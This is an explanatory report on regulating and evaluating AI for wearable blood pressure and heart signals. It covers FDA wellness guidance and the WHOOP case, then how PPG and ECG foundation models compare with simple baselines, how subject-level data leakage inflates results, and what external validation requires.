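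FDA applied this test to WHOOP, a fitness band maker whose Blood Pressure Insights feature gave wearers a daily estimate of systolic and diastolic pressure (the highest and lowest pressure in each heartbeat). WHOOP held that the feature was for wellness. FDA disagreed in a July 2025 warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), arguing mainly that a blood pressure estimate is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the label. FDA also cited the feature's design, a gauge in green, yellow and orange that marked a target range. Disclaimers did not help WHOOP, because FDA had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

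FDA added that the feature would not be low-risk even if its purpose were wellness. In its example, a person with hypertension gets falsely low readings at home and feels reassured. When a doctor then measures a high pressure, both attribute it to nerves in the clinic, known as white coat hypertension, and treatment is delayed or never starts.

Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported that WHOOP refused to disable its blood pressure feature. That September, the FDA's *Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025) told consumers to avoid every unauthorised watch or ring feature that claims to measure blood pressure.

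Less than four months later, the agency changed course. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, allows a non-invasive product to display blood pressure as a wellness product on several conditions. Its maker must not intend it for diagnosing or managing disease, or as a substitute for an authorised device. It must not prompt specific clinical action. Values that resemble clinical ones need validation, such as manufacturer testing or peer-reviewed literature. One example in the guidance is a wrist-worn device that estimates blood pressure from PPG and reports it alongside sleep and pulse rate.

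The wording of a message can decide whether a product counts as a wellness product or a medical device. A wellness product may suggest that evaluation by a professional could be helpful, but it must not name a disease, call the output abnormal, use a clinical threshold or provide ongoing monitoring of a disease. The hypothetical notification of "possible hypertension" is therefore a medical device claim. If the maker removed the disease name and the screening purpose, the product might count as wellness even with the same model. The hospital alarm is a device however it is worded, and so is a blood pressure reading sold for medical use. FDA has separately drafted guidance on testing cuffless blood pressure devices.

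Accounts differ on how much FDA's position on wearable blood pressure estimates has changed. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) describes a departure from the position FDA took in 2025. Hardian Health's *Blood pressure, wearables, and FDA General Wellness Guidance* answers "not really" to the question of whether wearables may now measure blood pressure without regulation or evidence. The two accounts are compatible, because FDA no longer treats every displayed estimate as having a medical purpose but still requires authorisation for measurements that do.

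FDA's guidance is not binding, so makers who rely on its new line have less security than they may think. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the law itself excludes only software for a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease from FDA's rules. For hardware, and for any product that mentions disease, FDA is choosing not to enforce those rules. FDA also still advises makers to consider whether it actively regulates products of the same type, a point it used against WHOOP in 2025.

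### The products and the objections that followed

Samsung launched blood pressure monitoring on its US watches on 31 March 2026. The watch shows systolic and diastolic values, and Samsung told Android Authority (2026) that a wellness feature is not subject to FDA clearance. But its launch announcement began with the 119.9 million US adults who have high blood pressure and then mentioned heart disease and stroke. The guidance rules out advertising that refers to specific diseases, except for accepted statements that healthy habits may lower the risk of a disease or help people live with it, so the announcement comes close to what the guidance prohibits.

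Oura, which makes a smart ring, took a more cautious approach. Its *Introducing Health Radar* describes a feature that follows patterns in night-time PPG over 30-day periods. The feature shows no systolic or diastolic values, according to MedTech Dive, though it can prompt the wearer to see a doctor. Omitting the numbers avoids the validation condition for clinical-looking values, but it also leaves the wearer with nothing to compare directly with a cuff reading.

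On 17 June 2026, FDA closed the WHOOP case and stated in *WHOOP, Inc* (2026) that it did not intend to enforce device requirements for the feature "as modified". The decision does not cover other products or later changes. WHOOP described its changes as "purely visual" in Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*. If so, the presentation and FDA's policy changed, but the accuracy of the estimates did not.

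The best argument for the looser line is consistency. FDA had long tolerated pulse rate and blood oxygen on wellness products. In a speech reported in MedTech Dive's *FDA guidance eases wearables oversight. But experts have questions about what’s next*, FDA commissioner Marty Makary said that permitting some measurements and not others did not always make sense from the outside. The reasoning in the WHOOP letter would also apply to pulse rate, which doctors use in diagnosis too. Supporters also expect better prevention. Ricky Bloomfield, chief medical officer of Oura, which benefits from the looser line, argues in a company post that clearer rules let wearables contribute to proactive care. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so an imperfect reading could lead someone to use a proper cuff when they otherwise never would have.

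The strongest objection concerns the word "validated". According to Martinez's summary in *When Does a Fitness Tracker Become a Medical Device?* (2026), Sullivan, Shlesinger and colleagues argue in *Unaddressed implications of the FDA's 2026 guidance on wellness devices* (2026) that FDA set no minimum for study design, sample size, diversity of participants, independent testing or publication. A maker could test 30 healthy employees sitting still and call the values validated. Jessilyn Dunn, the group's senior member, adds that people tend to confirm abnormal readings on a cleared device but accept normal ones. If so, wearers correct false alarms but not falsely normal readings, which are the errors FDA feared in 2025. Dunn calls her evidence anecdotal, and FDA gave no count of the WHOOP users who were monitoring hypertension, so nobody has yet shown how common this is.

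John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, doubts that disclaimers will contain the problem. In *It's time to rethink how wellness apps, devices are regulated*, Henry reports that Whyte compares wellness products to dietary supplements, whose buyers may assume the benefits are proven despite the mandatory disclaimer. Whyte would regulate products by what they do in practice as well as by what their makers claim, and would demand more of those that give individual physiological readings.

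The looser line is defensible for a trend without numbers, but much harder to defend for values in mmHg, because wearers will compare them with cuff readings and some will act on them. FDA notes that inclusion under the guidance does not establish that a product is safe or effective, so a hospital committee should treat a wellness reading as untested until it has seen the study that a medical claim would need. A maker who displays values in mmHg should run that study.

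### A narrow claim: Tempus ECG-PH

Tempus ECG-PH shows how much a maker has to exclude to make a clinical claim testable. FDA cleared the software on 21 August 2026 to detect signs of pulmonary hypertension, a mean pressure above 20 mmHg in the arteries that lead from the heart to the lungs. The clearance covers patients aged 40 or over who have breathlessness, fatigue, chest pain or swelling and no known history of the condition. The input is a resting 12-lead ECG recorded at a healthcare facility with gel electrodes on a compatible machine. Heart rhythms driven by a pacemaker are excluded. The output is "detected", "not detected" or "unclassifiable".

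The label also says that doctors should not start treatment on the result, or order right heart catheterisation, in which a tube measures the pressure from inside, on that basis alone. They should not use the software for serial monitoring, which Tempus has not validated, or repeat it within 12 months. The software takes the date of the patient's last prediction as an input, so the 12-month limit can be checked automatically. The clearance provides no evidence for running the same model continuously on a bedside monitor.

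Tempus tested the locked model on 1,016 ECGs from three US sites. Sensitivity was 87.9% and specificity 71.5%, with lower confidence limits above the preset minimums of 70% and 60%. About three quarters of those patients had pulmonary hypertension, compared with an assumed 5.6% in the intended population, so Tempus recalculated the predictive values for 5.6%. Among 1,000 such patients, the software would flag 49 of the 56 with pulmonary hypertension and 269 without it, a positive predictive value of 15.5%. That yield is reasonable if the next step is a heart ultrasound but poor if it is catheterization, which explains the warning.

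The negative predictive value was 99.0%, yet the label states that a negative result does not rule out the condition. A negative result lowers the risk from 5.6%, the prevalence among these patients, to about 1%.

The headline sensitivity also uses a stricter definition of disease than the claim does. It counts patients with a catheter pressure of 25 mmHg or more, or a clearly abnormal ultrasound, while the claim includes pressures above 20 mmHg. With the claim's threshold, sensitivity falls to 82.7%, because the software flagged 74 (57%) of the 129 patients who qualify only under the wider definition. These are the mildest cases, and a program for finding undiagnosed disease will include many of them.

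## Comparing the pre-trained features with simpler methods

After stating the claim, a developer needs to know whether the foundation model meets it better than a simpler method. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, runs on any watch, and an engineer can trace its errors to particular measurements. A network with tens of millions of weights is harder to check and needs more computation, so it should replace the simple method only if it is more accurate by a margin that matters to patients. Six comparisons on the same test participants help to show whether it is.

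| Comparison | What the developer runs | What a tie with the foundation model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | The average or median of the training labels, for everyone | The model has extracted nothing about the target |
| Random weights | The same network before any training, frozen, with a fitted probe | Pre-training added nothing useful for this task |
| Hand-made features | Pulse rate, beat-to-beat variability, pulse width and so on, with a simple predictor | Known measurements are enough |
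| Small network from scratch | A network that learns only from the task's labels | The labels are enough without pre-training |
| Demographics alone | Age, sex, height and weight, with no signal | The model may be estimating age or body size |
| Last known value | The patient's previous measurement, repeated | The medical record already answers the question |

A network with random weights is worth testing as a baseline because it still turns each waveform into hundreds of numbers. Some of these happen to follow the pulse rate or the pulse shape, and a linear probe can pick them out. When a frozen foundation model scores well above chance, much of its score may therefore come from the probe rather than from pre-training.

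Every method should use training data from the same people. The developer uses a separate validation group to choose settings, then scores each method on the test group once. One setting is the penalty that keeps a probe's weights small, which the developer needs to tune separately for each model. Kataria, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment*, found that a fixed penalty can rank random and pre-trained features in the wrong order when training data are few.

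Each score also needs a confidence interval, usually from a bootstrap. The developer draws people at random from the test group, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original group, then recomputes the score. After 1,000 samples, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. To compare two models, the developer computes the difference between their scores in every sample. If the interval for that difference includes zero, the test doesn't show which model is better. Each sample should include all the segments from each person drawn, because segments from one person resemble each other and drawing them individually makes the interval too narrow.

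### PPG models against traditional methods

Kataria and colleagues at Emory University, some of whom helped develop GPT-PPG, compared eight foundation models on 23 evaluations. Four were PPG-specific models (PaPaGei, Pulse-PPG and two sizes of GPT-PPG). The other four (MOMENT, Chronos-2, TimesFM and Moirai-2) were general time-series models trained on data such as weather, electricity use and web traffic.

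The group fully fine-tuned all eight pre-trained models and compared them with eight traditional methods. Six of these methods, including ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) and several kinds of decision trees, used 37 hand-made features of each PPG window. The other two were small neural networks trained only on the task's labelled waveforms.

In each evaluation, the model with the best average score earned one win, which tied models shared. The specialists won 10, the general models 7.5 and the traditional methods 5.5. Pulse-PPG earned 8 of the specialists' wins. This counting somewhat favoured the foundation models because the group used validation data to choose one traditional method per evaluation. The traditional methods therefore had one attempt on each test set, while the specialists and the general models had four each.

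| Task and data | Best foundation model | Best traditional method |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, Stanford (F1) | Pulse-PPG, 93.9% | Small convolutional network, 86.5% |
| Atrial fibrillation, Simband (F1) | Chronos-2, 69.7% | Logistic regression, 68.2% |
| Heart rate in daily life (mean absolute error) | Pulse-PPG, 5.9 beats/min | Decision trees, 24.3 beats/min |
| Breathing rate, intensive care (mean absolute error) | Chronos-2, 4.17 breaths/min | Small convolutional network, 4.15 breaths/min |
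| Systolic pressure, PPG-BP (mean absolute error) | GPT-PPG, 15.31 mmHg | Ridge regression, 15.27 mmHg |
| Systolic pressure, Aurora, automatic cuff (mean absolute error) | Pulse-PPG, 17.1 mmHg | Small convolutional network, 18.8 mmHg |
| Systolic pressure, Aurora, cuff and stethoscope (mean absolute error) | Chronos-2, 13.3 mmHg | Small convolutional network, 13.0 mmHg |

Traditional methods won three of the six blood pressure evaluations. On PPG-BP, which has 219 participants, ridge regression led by 0.04 mmHg, but the uncertainty of each score was more than 1 mmHg, so the result is best read as a tie. A tie still counts against the foundation models, since they cost far more to build and run.

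The two atrial fibrillation results need a baseline of their own, because F1 depends on how many recordings have the condition. If a fraction p of the recordings come from atrial fibrillation, a rule that flags every recording scores

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

About 31% of the Stanford segments and 41% of the Simband segments show atrial fibrillation. If the test groups resemble the whole datasets, flagging every segment would score about 47% on Stanford and 58% on Simband. Pulse-PPG had the highest score on Stanford, 93.9%, but reached only 60.6% on Simband, well below logistic regression.

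Simband has about 7 hours of labelled PPG from 98 hospital patients, compared with 285 hours in the Stanford data. Pre-training should help most when labels are scarce, but on Simband the best foundation model scored 1.5 points higher than logistic regression, with an uncertainty of nearly 4 points.

A weak baseline can make a model look good. For breathing rate in intensive care, a textbook method that reads breathing from slow drifts in the PPG had an average error of 8.0 breaths per minute. A maker who reported only that comparison could claim that a foundation model nearly halves the error, although a small network trained from scratch does equally well. For heart rate in daily life, the simple method was the stronger baseline. Timing the beats gave an error of 16.8 beats per minute, compared with 24.3 for the chosen decision trees. Pulse-PPG's error was 5.9, so pre-training clearly helped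 there.

### Age, body size and the last test result

Kataria and colleagues also predicted blood pressure without any signal, using a linear regression on age, height and weight. They tested it on BUT-PPG, a set of ten-second smartphone recordings from 50 people. The regression's systolic error was 7.3 mmHg, compared with 14.0 mmHg for the best foundation model, and the diastolic errors were 6.2 and 7.5 mmHg. This comparison gave the foundation models an advantage, because the group used each model family's best result across sizes and tuning methods.

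On the same recordings, the best model estimated heart rate with an error of 10.1 beats per minute, compared with 10.7 for estimates based on age, height and weight. Pulse rate is what a PPG shows most directly, so such a small improvement suggests that many of the recordings were too poor to use.

Using the patient's previous result as the prediction beat the best foundation model in 12 of 13 comparisons, which covered six blood tests and two heart ultrasound measures. In the Emory group's intensive care data from San Francisco, the error for sodium was 1.7 mEq/L with the previous result and 3.6 mEq/L with the best model. The exception was glucose in MIMIC-III, a public intensive care database, where the error was 38.1 mg/dL with the previous result and 35.0 mg/dL with the best model.

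Some of these margins are suspiciously large. The last recorded value predicted ejection fraction to within 0.8 percentage points and left ventricular mass to within 0.5 grams. Two separate ultrasounds rarely agree so closely, so the record may often have contained the same examination twice. The blood test comparisons are more believable, and they are enough to show that a model that estimates potassium has to be more accurate than the last potassium value in the chart.

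The last value performs worst when a patient's condition changes, which is when a continuous monitor would be most useful. For each of four blood tests, Kataria and colleagues therefore looked separately at patients whose results had crossed a clinical threshold. When an abnormal result had returned to normal, a foundation model performed better than the last value on all four tests. When a normal result had become abnormal, a foundation model performed better on only two, troponin and lactate. They present this as a hypothesis for prospective studies to test.

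Chronos-2's potassium error was 0.32 mEq/L both in patients with normal results and in those who had returned to normal, but 1.00 mEq/L in those whose potassium had become abnormal. A model that predicted normal potassium for everyone would also produce this pattern.

MOMENT had the lowest error for newly raised lactate, but its error for normal lactate was nearly twice that of Chronos-2, which would be expected if it predicted higher values for all patients. Comparing the models with a constant prediction on the same patient groups would show whether they were tracking individual patients' lactate.

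### What pre-training adds to random weights

One common measure already contains the constant guess. For true values y, predictions ŷ and an average true value ȳ,

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Kataria and colleagues fitted linear probes to frozen versions of MOMENT and Chronos-2 with random weights, with the released weights, and after pre-training on 80,000 hours of PPG. They used a wider set of 51 evaluations, 45 of which involve predicting a number. For these, an R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than giving everyone the average, and 1 means they are perfect. On 30 of the 45, none of the models extracted any predictive signal.

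The probes could not predict most of the blood chemistry targets, which makes benchmark wins on such targets less meaningful. PPG may still contain information about them, because the analysis covered only short windows, frozen features and linear probes. Six of the original 23 evaluations were blood tests, and on potassium every method's error lay between 0.46 and 0.50 mEq/L. Without those six, the specialists would have 7.5 wins, the general models 5.5 and the traditional methods 4, so the ranking would stay the same.

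On the 15 regression tasks that carried signal, the released MOMENT was no better than the same model with random weights (median difference in R² 0.005, interval −0.001 to 0.017). Chronos-2 gained 0.051 over random weights. Pre-training on PPG raised R² by 0.067 for MOMENT and 0.080 for Chronos-2. Pre-training can help, but a reviewer can't tell how much from a pre-trained model's final score alone.

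The pre-training loss can't replace this test. Kataria and colleagues built several networks that differed only in how they exchange information between patches of a signal, and trained each to rebuild hidden stretches of PPG. The standard transformer had an error of 0.0091 to 0.0093 on held-out recordings. One recurrent network, which passes information along the signal step by step, had a slightly higher error of 0.0095 to 0.0097, but its frozen features were better than the transformer's on 13 of 16 tasks. The group suspects that the transformer copied neighbouring beats as a shortcut.

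### Frozen or fine-tuned, small or large

The 51 evaluations compared two general models, MOMENT and Chronos-2, with two PPG specialists, GPT-PPG and MOMENT-PPG, a version of MOMENT that the group had trained on PPG from scratch. With frozen weights, the best specialist detected atrial fibrillation in the Stanford data with an F1 of 85.8%, compared with 66.8% for the best general model. After full fine-tuning on PPG, the scores were 91.0% and 89.6%, so the gap narrowed from 19.0 to 1.4 percentage points.

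Fine-tuning can also change how models rank. Chronos-2 recognised which of 35 people a recording came from 31% of the time when frozen and 88% after fine-tuning. MOMENT-PPG had the second-best frozen features of the four families for classification, but after fine-tuning it came last in activity recognition and in identifying people. Developers should therefore compare models in the form they plan to ship, whether that is one frozen encoder shared by several products or a model fine-tuned for each task.

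Model size was a poor guide to performance. In the three model families that came in three sizes, the largest version gave the best fine-tuned classification result in 5 of 18 cases, about as often as expected by chance. Kataria and colleagues found a similar rate, about one in three, on the tasks that predict a number. A smaller version is worth testing before choosing a larger one.

### ECG and PPG from emergency visits

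*SignalMC-MED* (Gustafsson, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested frozen features on longer recordings, with ten minutes of simultaneous PPG and single-lead ECG from each of 22,256 adult emergency department visits. The 20 tasks were to predict age, sex, whether the patient went home, eight laboratory values and nine groups of earlier diagnoses. The researchers cut each recording into 60 segments, ran each segment through a frozen model, averaged the features and fitted a linear predictor.

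The test patients came later than the training patients, and no patient was in both sets. None of the tested models had been pre-trained on the source dataset, MC-MED. AnyPPG could not have been tested fairly here, because most of its training hours came from MC-MED.

CSFM with both signals ranked first among 24 combinations of model and input signal, with an average rank of 1.4 across the five groups of tasks. xECG, a model pre-trained only on ECGs, followed with 3.8, then ECGFounder with 5.0 and hand-made features with 5.6. Xiao Gu, who led the development of CSFM, is also an author of the benchmark, so a group with no stake in any of the models should repeat the comparison.

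Hand-made features were strongest on the diagnosis codes, where ECG measurements alone reached an average AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.735 for CSFM with both signals. CSFM did better on laboratory values, with an average correlation of 0.374 between predicted and true values, compared with 0.319 for the ECG measurements. Adding the hand-made ECG features to the learned ones consistently improved performance, so developers have little reason to discard the hand-made features.

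In Gustafsson and colleagues' comparison, PaPaGei came seventh of eight models when PPG was the only input, behind the general time-series models MOMENT and Chronos-Bolt, an earlier relative of Chronos-2. PaPaGei was the only model tested that had been pre-trained purely on PPG, so this result conflicts with their conclusion that models built for heart signals consistently beat general ones. Larger versions of a model did not reliably beat smaller ones. Ten minutes of signal gave better results than shorter recordings, and CSFM's lead over hand-made features shrank as recordings grew longer.

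The diagnosis labels come from each patient's medical history, so a person with a past diagnosis of atrial fibrillation counts as positive even if their heart beat normally throughout the visit. The AUROC of 0.86 that CSFM reached with ECG therefore measures how well it recognises people with such a history. Showing that it detects atrial fibrillation as it happens would require labels for the rhythm during the recording.

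The benchmark also lacks a comparison with age and sex alone. CSFM's features predicted age with a correlation of 0.84, and many of the diagnoses become more common with age. The best result among the laboratory values was a correlation of 0.61 for eGFR, an estimate of kidney function. Laboratories calculate eGFR from a blood test and the patient's age and sex, so a model can predict part of it without detecting anything about the kidneys.

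Neither benchmark covers the diagnostic 12-lead ECG. Kataria and colleagues point to *OpenECG*, a 2025 benchmark built from 1.2 million public records. For a 12-lead product, the most informative baseline is probably a network trained from scratch, which caught up with ECG-FM on both ECG interpretation tasks once labels were plentiful.

### How the choice of tasks and rivals changes the ranking

Papers that introduce a model tend to rank it first. A 2024 paper by GPT-PPG's developers included "SOTA performance" (state of the art) in its title, but in a later comparison by Kataria and colleagues, the two versions of GPT-PPG together won 1.5 of 23 evaluations. Such differences can arise without dishonesty, because developers choose the tasks, recording lengths and competing methods, and they know their own model best.

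Whether the specialist or general models come out ahead depends on which models and tasks are included. On the same 23 evaluations, the specialists led by 10 wins to 7.5 when Pulse-PPG was included, but the general models led by 14.25 to 8.75 in the four-family comparison, which left out Pulse-PPG and included several sizes of each model. After fine-tuning, the specialists led by 22.75 to 22.25 on all 45 regression evaluations but trailed by 7.75 to 9.25 on the 17 from the original set.

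*RAE-PPG* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a PPG model and ranked it first, but also included enough checks to show how firm the ranking is. The model learns from recordings of 10, then 30, then 240 seconds. In the main comparison with five other PPG foundation models, all frozen, it had the best score on 12 of 18 tasks and an average rank of 1.44, with AnyPPG next at 2.39. The developers gave each task an input length at which RAE-PPG had already learned the relevant features. PaPaGei, which takes ten-second inputs, had to process longer recordings in pieces.

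The wins on individual tasks are less certain than the average result. Some test groups had only six or eight people, and RAE-PPG's error of 9.5 mmHg for systolic pressure had an interval from 5.2 to 14.9. The developers repeated seven tasks, holding out each participant in turn for testing. RAE-PPG scored better than the best rival on five of the seven, but the only paired interval that excluded zero was for heart rate in daily life, and it favoured AnyPPG, which had an error of 7.3 beats per minute compared with 8.6 for RAE-PPG.

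Across 1,000 bootstrap draws, RAE-PPG still had the best average rank, 1.66 compared with 2.48 for AnyPPG. Lee and colleagues also repeated the pre-training five times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. RAE-PPG beat the best rival on the same ten tasks in every run and lost on the same five, while the result varied on the other three. Its average rank in the repeats was between 1.56 and 1.72, always worse than in the run that the paper reports.

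Both papers use the Stanford dataset, and their results show how much the set-up can affect performance. Kataria and colleagues fine-tuned Pulse-PPG on 25-second segments and got an F1 of 93.9%. Lee and colleagues froze the same model's weights, used only the middle ten seconds of each segment, and got an AUROC of 0.69. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but an AUROC of 0.69 is weak. Lee and colleagues also removed eight people who appeared in both the validation and test sets of the released data, although Kataria and colleagues describe that split as free of overlap.

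The Emory group gives an uncertainty of ±0.4 points for that F1, apparently from resampling segments. Lee and colleagues instead resampled their 30 participants, and their interval for Pulse-PPG's AUROC was 0.63 to 0.72.

Pre-training data can matter as much as the training method. Lee and colleagues retrained RAE-PPG's five rivals on recordings from RAE-PPG's training set. RAE-PPG kept 12 first places, but PaPaGei-P, the version that pairs segments from the same person, rose from fifth to second. AnyPPG fell from second to third after training on about a fifth of its original hours. Pulse-PPG, originally trained on wearable data from daily life, fell from fourth to last after retraining on hospital recordings. A hospital choosing among released models should use the ranking of the released weights, while a developer choosing a training method should use the ranking after retraining, because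 only then did the models learn from similar data.

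## Testing on new patients, hospitals and devices

When a model beats simpler methods on one dataset, it has been tested only on people recorded by the same staff with the same sensors. The developer should first check the result for leakage, which occurs when information from the test recordings reaches the model during development. Leakage can make a useless blood pressure model appear accurate enough to sell. The next step is external validation, which means testing the unchanged model on data from another institution, device or population.

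### The same person in training and test data

If developers randomly assign short windows cut from long recordings to the training and test sets, nearly every person has windows in both. A subject-wise split prevents this by putting all of a person's windows in one set.

A hypothetical dataset shows how much a random split can overstate a model's accuracy. In it, people's average systolic pressures have a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, and each person's readings vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 7 mmHg. If both distributions are normal, always guessing the mean of either one gives a mean absolute error of about 0.8 (√(2/π)) times its standard deviation.

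Same people in both sets: 0.8 × 7 ≈ 5.6 mmHg

New people only: 0.8 × √(20² + 7²) ≈ 17 mmHg

With the random split, the model only has to identify whose pulse it has received and output that person's average pressure from the training data. It has no such average for a new person, so it outputs the population average instead. The model hasn't learned how the pulse changes with blood pressure in either case, but its errors with the random split still have a standard deviation of 7 mmHg, which is within the limit of about 8 mmHg that standards for cuffs commonly set.

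The shortcut is realistic, since the fine-tuned Chronos-2 could usually tell which person a PPG came from. Mehta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the challenges of blood pressure estimation via photoplethysmogram*, measured the shortcut's effect on PPG2ABP, a network that converts PPG into an arterial pressure waveform. PPG2ABP's published code cuts intensive care recordings of about six minutes into ten-second windows that start every five seconds, so each window shares half its signal with the next. After a random 80–20 split, about 96% of test windows overlap at least one training window (1 − 0.2²).

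When the researchers divided individual recordings between the training and test sets, the error in systolic blood pressure had a standard deviation of 8.0 mmHg. This rose to 16.2 mmHg when they kept each recording whole but allowed other recordings of the same patient into the training set, and to 23.1 mmHg when they tested on entirely new patients.

The drop in accuracy also appears on PulseDB, a benchmark of more than five million ten-second segments from 5,361 intensive care and surgical patients. Wang, Mohseni and colleagues (2023) built it because earlier studies were hard to compare, having used different people and pre-processing. Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff (2025) trained five kinds of network on it in *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation*. Their main network had a mean absolute systolic error of 9.4 mmHg when the test people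 were also in the training set. When it was trained and tested on separate people, the error was 14.0 mmHg, compared with about 16.5 mmHg for always guessing the median. The version trained and tested on the same people had an error of 15.5 mmHg on new people, about 1 mmHg better than guessing the median.

Leakage can also lead a developer to choose the wrong network. In that study, the simplest network, LeNet1D, did worse than much larger networks on the shared split, with an error of 14.7 mmHg. On new people its error was 13.9 mmHg, about the same as theirs, because their advantage had come from memorising patients.

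*A benchmark for machine-learning based non-invasive blood pressure estimation using photoplethysmogram* describes the same comparison on four smaller datasets. When the models were tested on new people, their errors on two of the datasets were between 92% and 98% of the error from guessing the average. With a random split, some fell below 60%. Those two datasets had the most consecutive segments per person, and one of them, from the UCI repository, had no patient identifiers. The benchmark held out a whole part of the UCI data instead of splitting it at random. Nie and colleagues also tested AnyPPG on UCI data, and they split datasets at random wherever they could not identify people, so a low error there is weak evidence of accuracy on new people.

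Researchers still split overlapping windows at random. *From PPG to Blood Pressure at the Edge* uses 129,276 windows, each sharing 75% of its signal with the next, and randomly assigns 70% to training and 30% to testing. The researchers took a precaution against identical segments in both sets, but neighbouring windows overlap without being identical, so about 91% of the test windows would still share three quarters of their signal with a training window.

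Splitting windows at random within people is too generous a test of a blood pressure device that its user has initialised with a cuff, though some researchers defend it as a simulation of that use. Initialisation typically supplies one reading, or a few, and the device then runs forward in time, whereas a random split supplies many labelled windows from before and after each test window. *Peak-Independent Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitoring Using a Smart Sock* reports results for new people and for a random split within people, and presents the second as use after an initial cuff reading. A fairer test uses a person's earlier recordings for initialisation and later ones, preferably from another day, for scoring. *Optical methods for cuffless blood pressure measurements*, a review, counts a study as leaking if data from one person within the same 24 hours appear in both the training and test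 sets.

### Leaks that survive a subject-wise split

Test recordings can influence training even when no person appears in both the training and test sets. This happens if developers compute the average used for scaling, or the cut-off for signal quality, from the whole dataset. They should compute such values from the training set alone. *Context-Augmented, Session-Calibrated Blood Pressure Tracking from Photoplethysmography* (2026) provides another example of leakage, in models that predict the change in pressure since a cuff reading. For the initial reading, the change is close to zero by definition. If an input column marks those rows, a model can get them right without using the pulse, even for people who were not in the training set.

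Filtering can also use the arterial pressure that the model is meant to estimate. PulseDB excludes segments in which the correlation between the PPG and the arterial pressure waveform is below 0.9, according to *Change Point–Aware Evaluation and Re-Calibration of PPG-Based Blood Pressure Estimation* (2026). A watch has no arterial waveform, so it can't reject the same segments, and its errors in use may be larger. Other developers removed unusual pressures as outliers. Mehta and colleagues trained one network on three ranges of systolic pressure. The standard deviation of its error was 15.8 mmHg over the range from 65 to 200 mmHg and 12.4 mmHg over the range from 75 to 150 mmHg, which leaves out everyone with moderate or severe hypertension.

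With foundation models, the test people may also have been in the unlabelled pre-training data. The network can't learn their blood pressure from that data, but it can adapt its features to their pulses, an advantage it won't have with a new customer. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) notes that heart-signal collections often contain many correlated windows from each of relatively few people, which may make participants easier to detect from a network's outputs.

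Developers of PPG and ECG models could copy an audit described in *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026), a paper on models for brain recordings. The paper compares the pre-training data of every model, including its own, with every test dataset. It distinguishes corpus overlap, in which the test dataset was itself part of the pre-training data, from domain overlap, in which the pre-training data included a different dataset of the same kind. It treats domain overlap as an ordinary benefit of pre-training and only corpus overlap as leakage, and it marks the models affected by leakage in its results.

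An audit for patients who appear in both the pre-training and test data would raise questions about *Biosignal Fingerprinting* (2026). The paper pre-trained a model for PPG and ECG on PulseDB, which includes MIMIC-III, and on CODE, a large Brazilian ECG archive. It then evaluated the model on MIMIC-III and on CODE-15, a sample of CODE. It may have kept the patients apart, but a reviewer can't tell from the dataset names and should ask for lists of patients. Geenjaar and colleagues made this check easy by releasing the list of files they used for pre-training. *Wavelet-Driven Masked Multiscale Reconstruction for PPG Foundation Models* (2026) excluded every person in the pre-training data from all later tests. If a test set does include people from the pre-training data, the developer can score them separately and report the gap.

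Tuning on the test set is harder for outsiders to detect. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each version's test score by about 0.5 mmHg. If the chance errors are independent, the best-scoring version will look, on average, about 0.9 mmHg better than it is. The developer can avoid this by using the validation group to choose a version. A reviewer can ask how many versions the developer scored on the test data and request a table like the one in *CALM-BP* (2026), which lists each leakage risk beside the step taken against it.

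### From later patients to daily life

External validation begins when the model meets data that its developers did not prepare. Each kind of test below changes something else.

| Test data | What changes | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| New people, same dataset | The people | Recognising individuals |
| Later patients, same hospital | Equipment, treatments, coding habits | Dependence on past practice |
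| Another hospital | Patient mix, machines, style of reporting | Dependence on one hospital's routines |
| Another device | Sensor, body site, sampling rate, software | Dependence on one signal shape |
| Free-living wear | Movement, posture, looseness of fit | Accuracy only in people who keep still |

The developer must hold the weights, filters and cut-offs fixed throughout the test. Papers on foundation models often use "unseen dataset" in a weaker sense. Geenjaar and colleagues tested their model on six unseen datasets, ranging from clinic recordings to daily life, but fitted a new linear probe on labelled data from people in each one. This shows that the features carry over to new signals, but a hospital that buys a finished product receives fixed features and a fixed probe, so it needs a test of both together.

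Pre-trained ECG and PPG models often lack any external test. A systematic review that searched the literature in July 2025 excluded 37 pre-trained ECG models that did not meet its criteria. Of these, 31 lacked public code or weights and 16 lacked a test on an external dataset; some lacked both. The review also excluded 20 pre-trained PPG models, of which 16 lacked code or weights and 7 lacked an external test.

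Moulaeifard and colleagues tested their PulseDB-trained networks on four other datasets, with mostly poor results. The table gives mean absolute systolic errors in mmHg for two versions of the main network, one trained on surgical patients and one on intensive care patients. For comparison, the second column gives the error from guessing each dataset's average pressure, taken from the earlier four-dataset benchmark.

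| External dataset | Guessing its average | Trained on surgical patients | Trained on intensive care patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, intensive care | 17.6 | 18.5 | 35.7 |
| UCI, intensive care | 17.6 | 25.1 | 40.6 |
| PPG-BP, 219 seated people | 16.4 | 18.7 | 35.7 |
| BCG, 40 mostly healthy people | 12.3 | 10.1 | 17.1 |

The intensive care version did badly even on the Sensors dataset, although its training data and Sensors both come from the MIMIC-III database. Moulaeifard and colleagues found that errors grew as the distribution of blood pressures moved further from the training data. That can't fully explain the model's error of 35.7 mmHg on Sensors, because guessing the training patients' average of 123 mmHg for everyone would give an error of only about 20 mmHg. Differences in signal preparation, such as another group's filters or the switch from ten-second to five-second segments,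 probably also affected the model's estimates.

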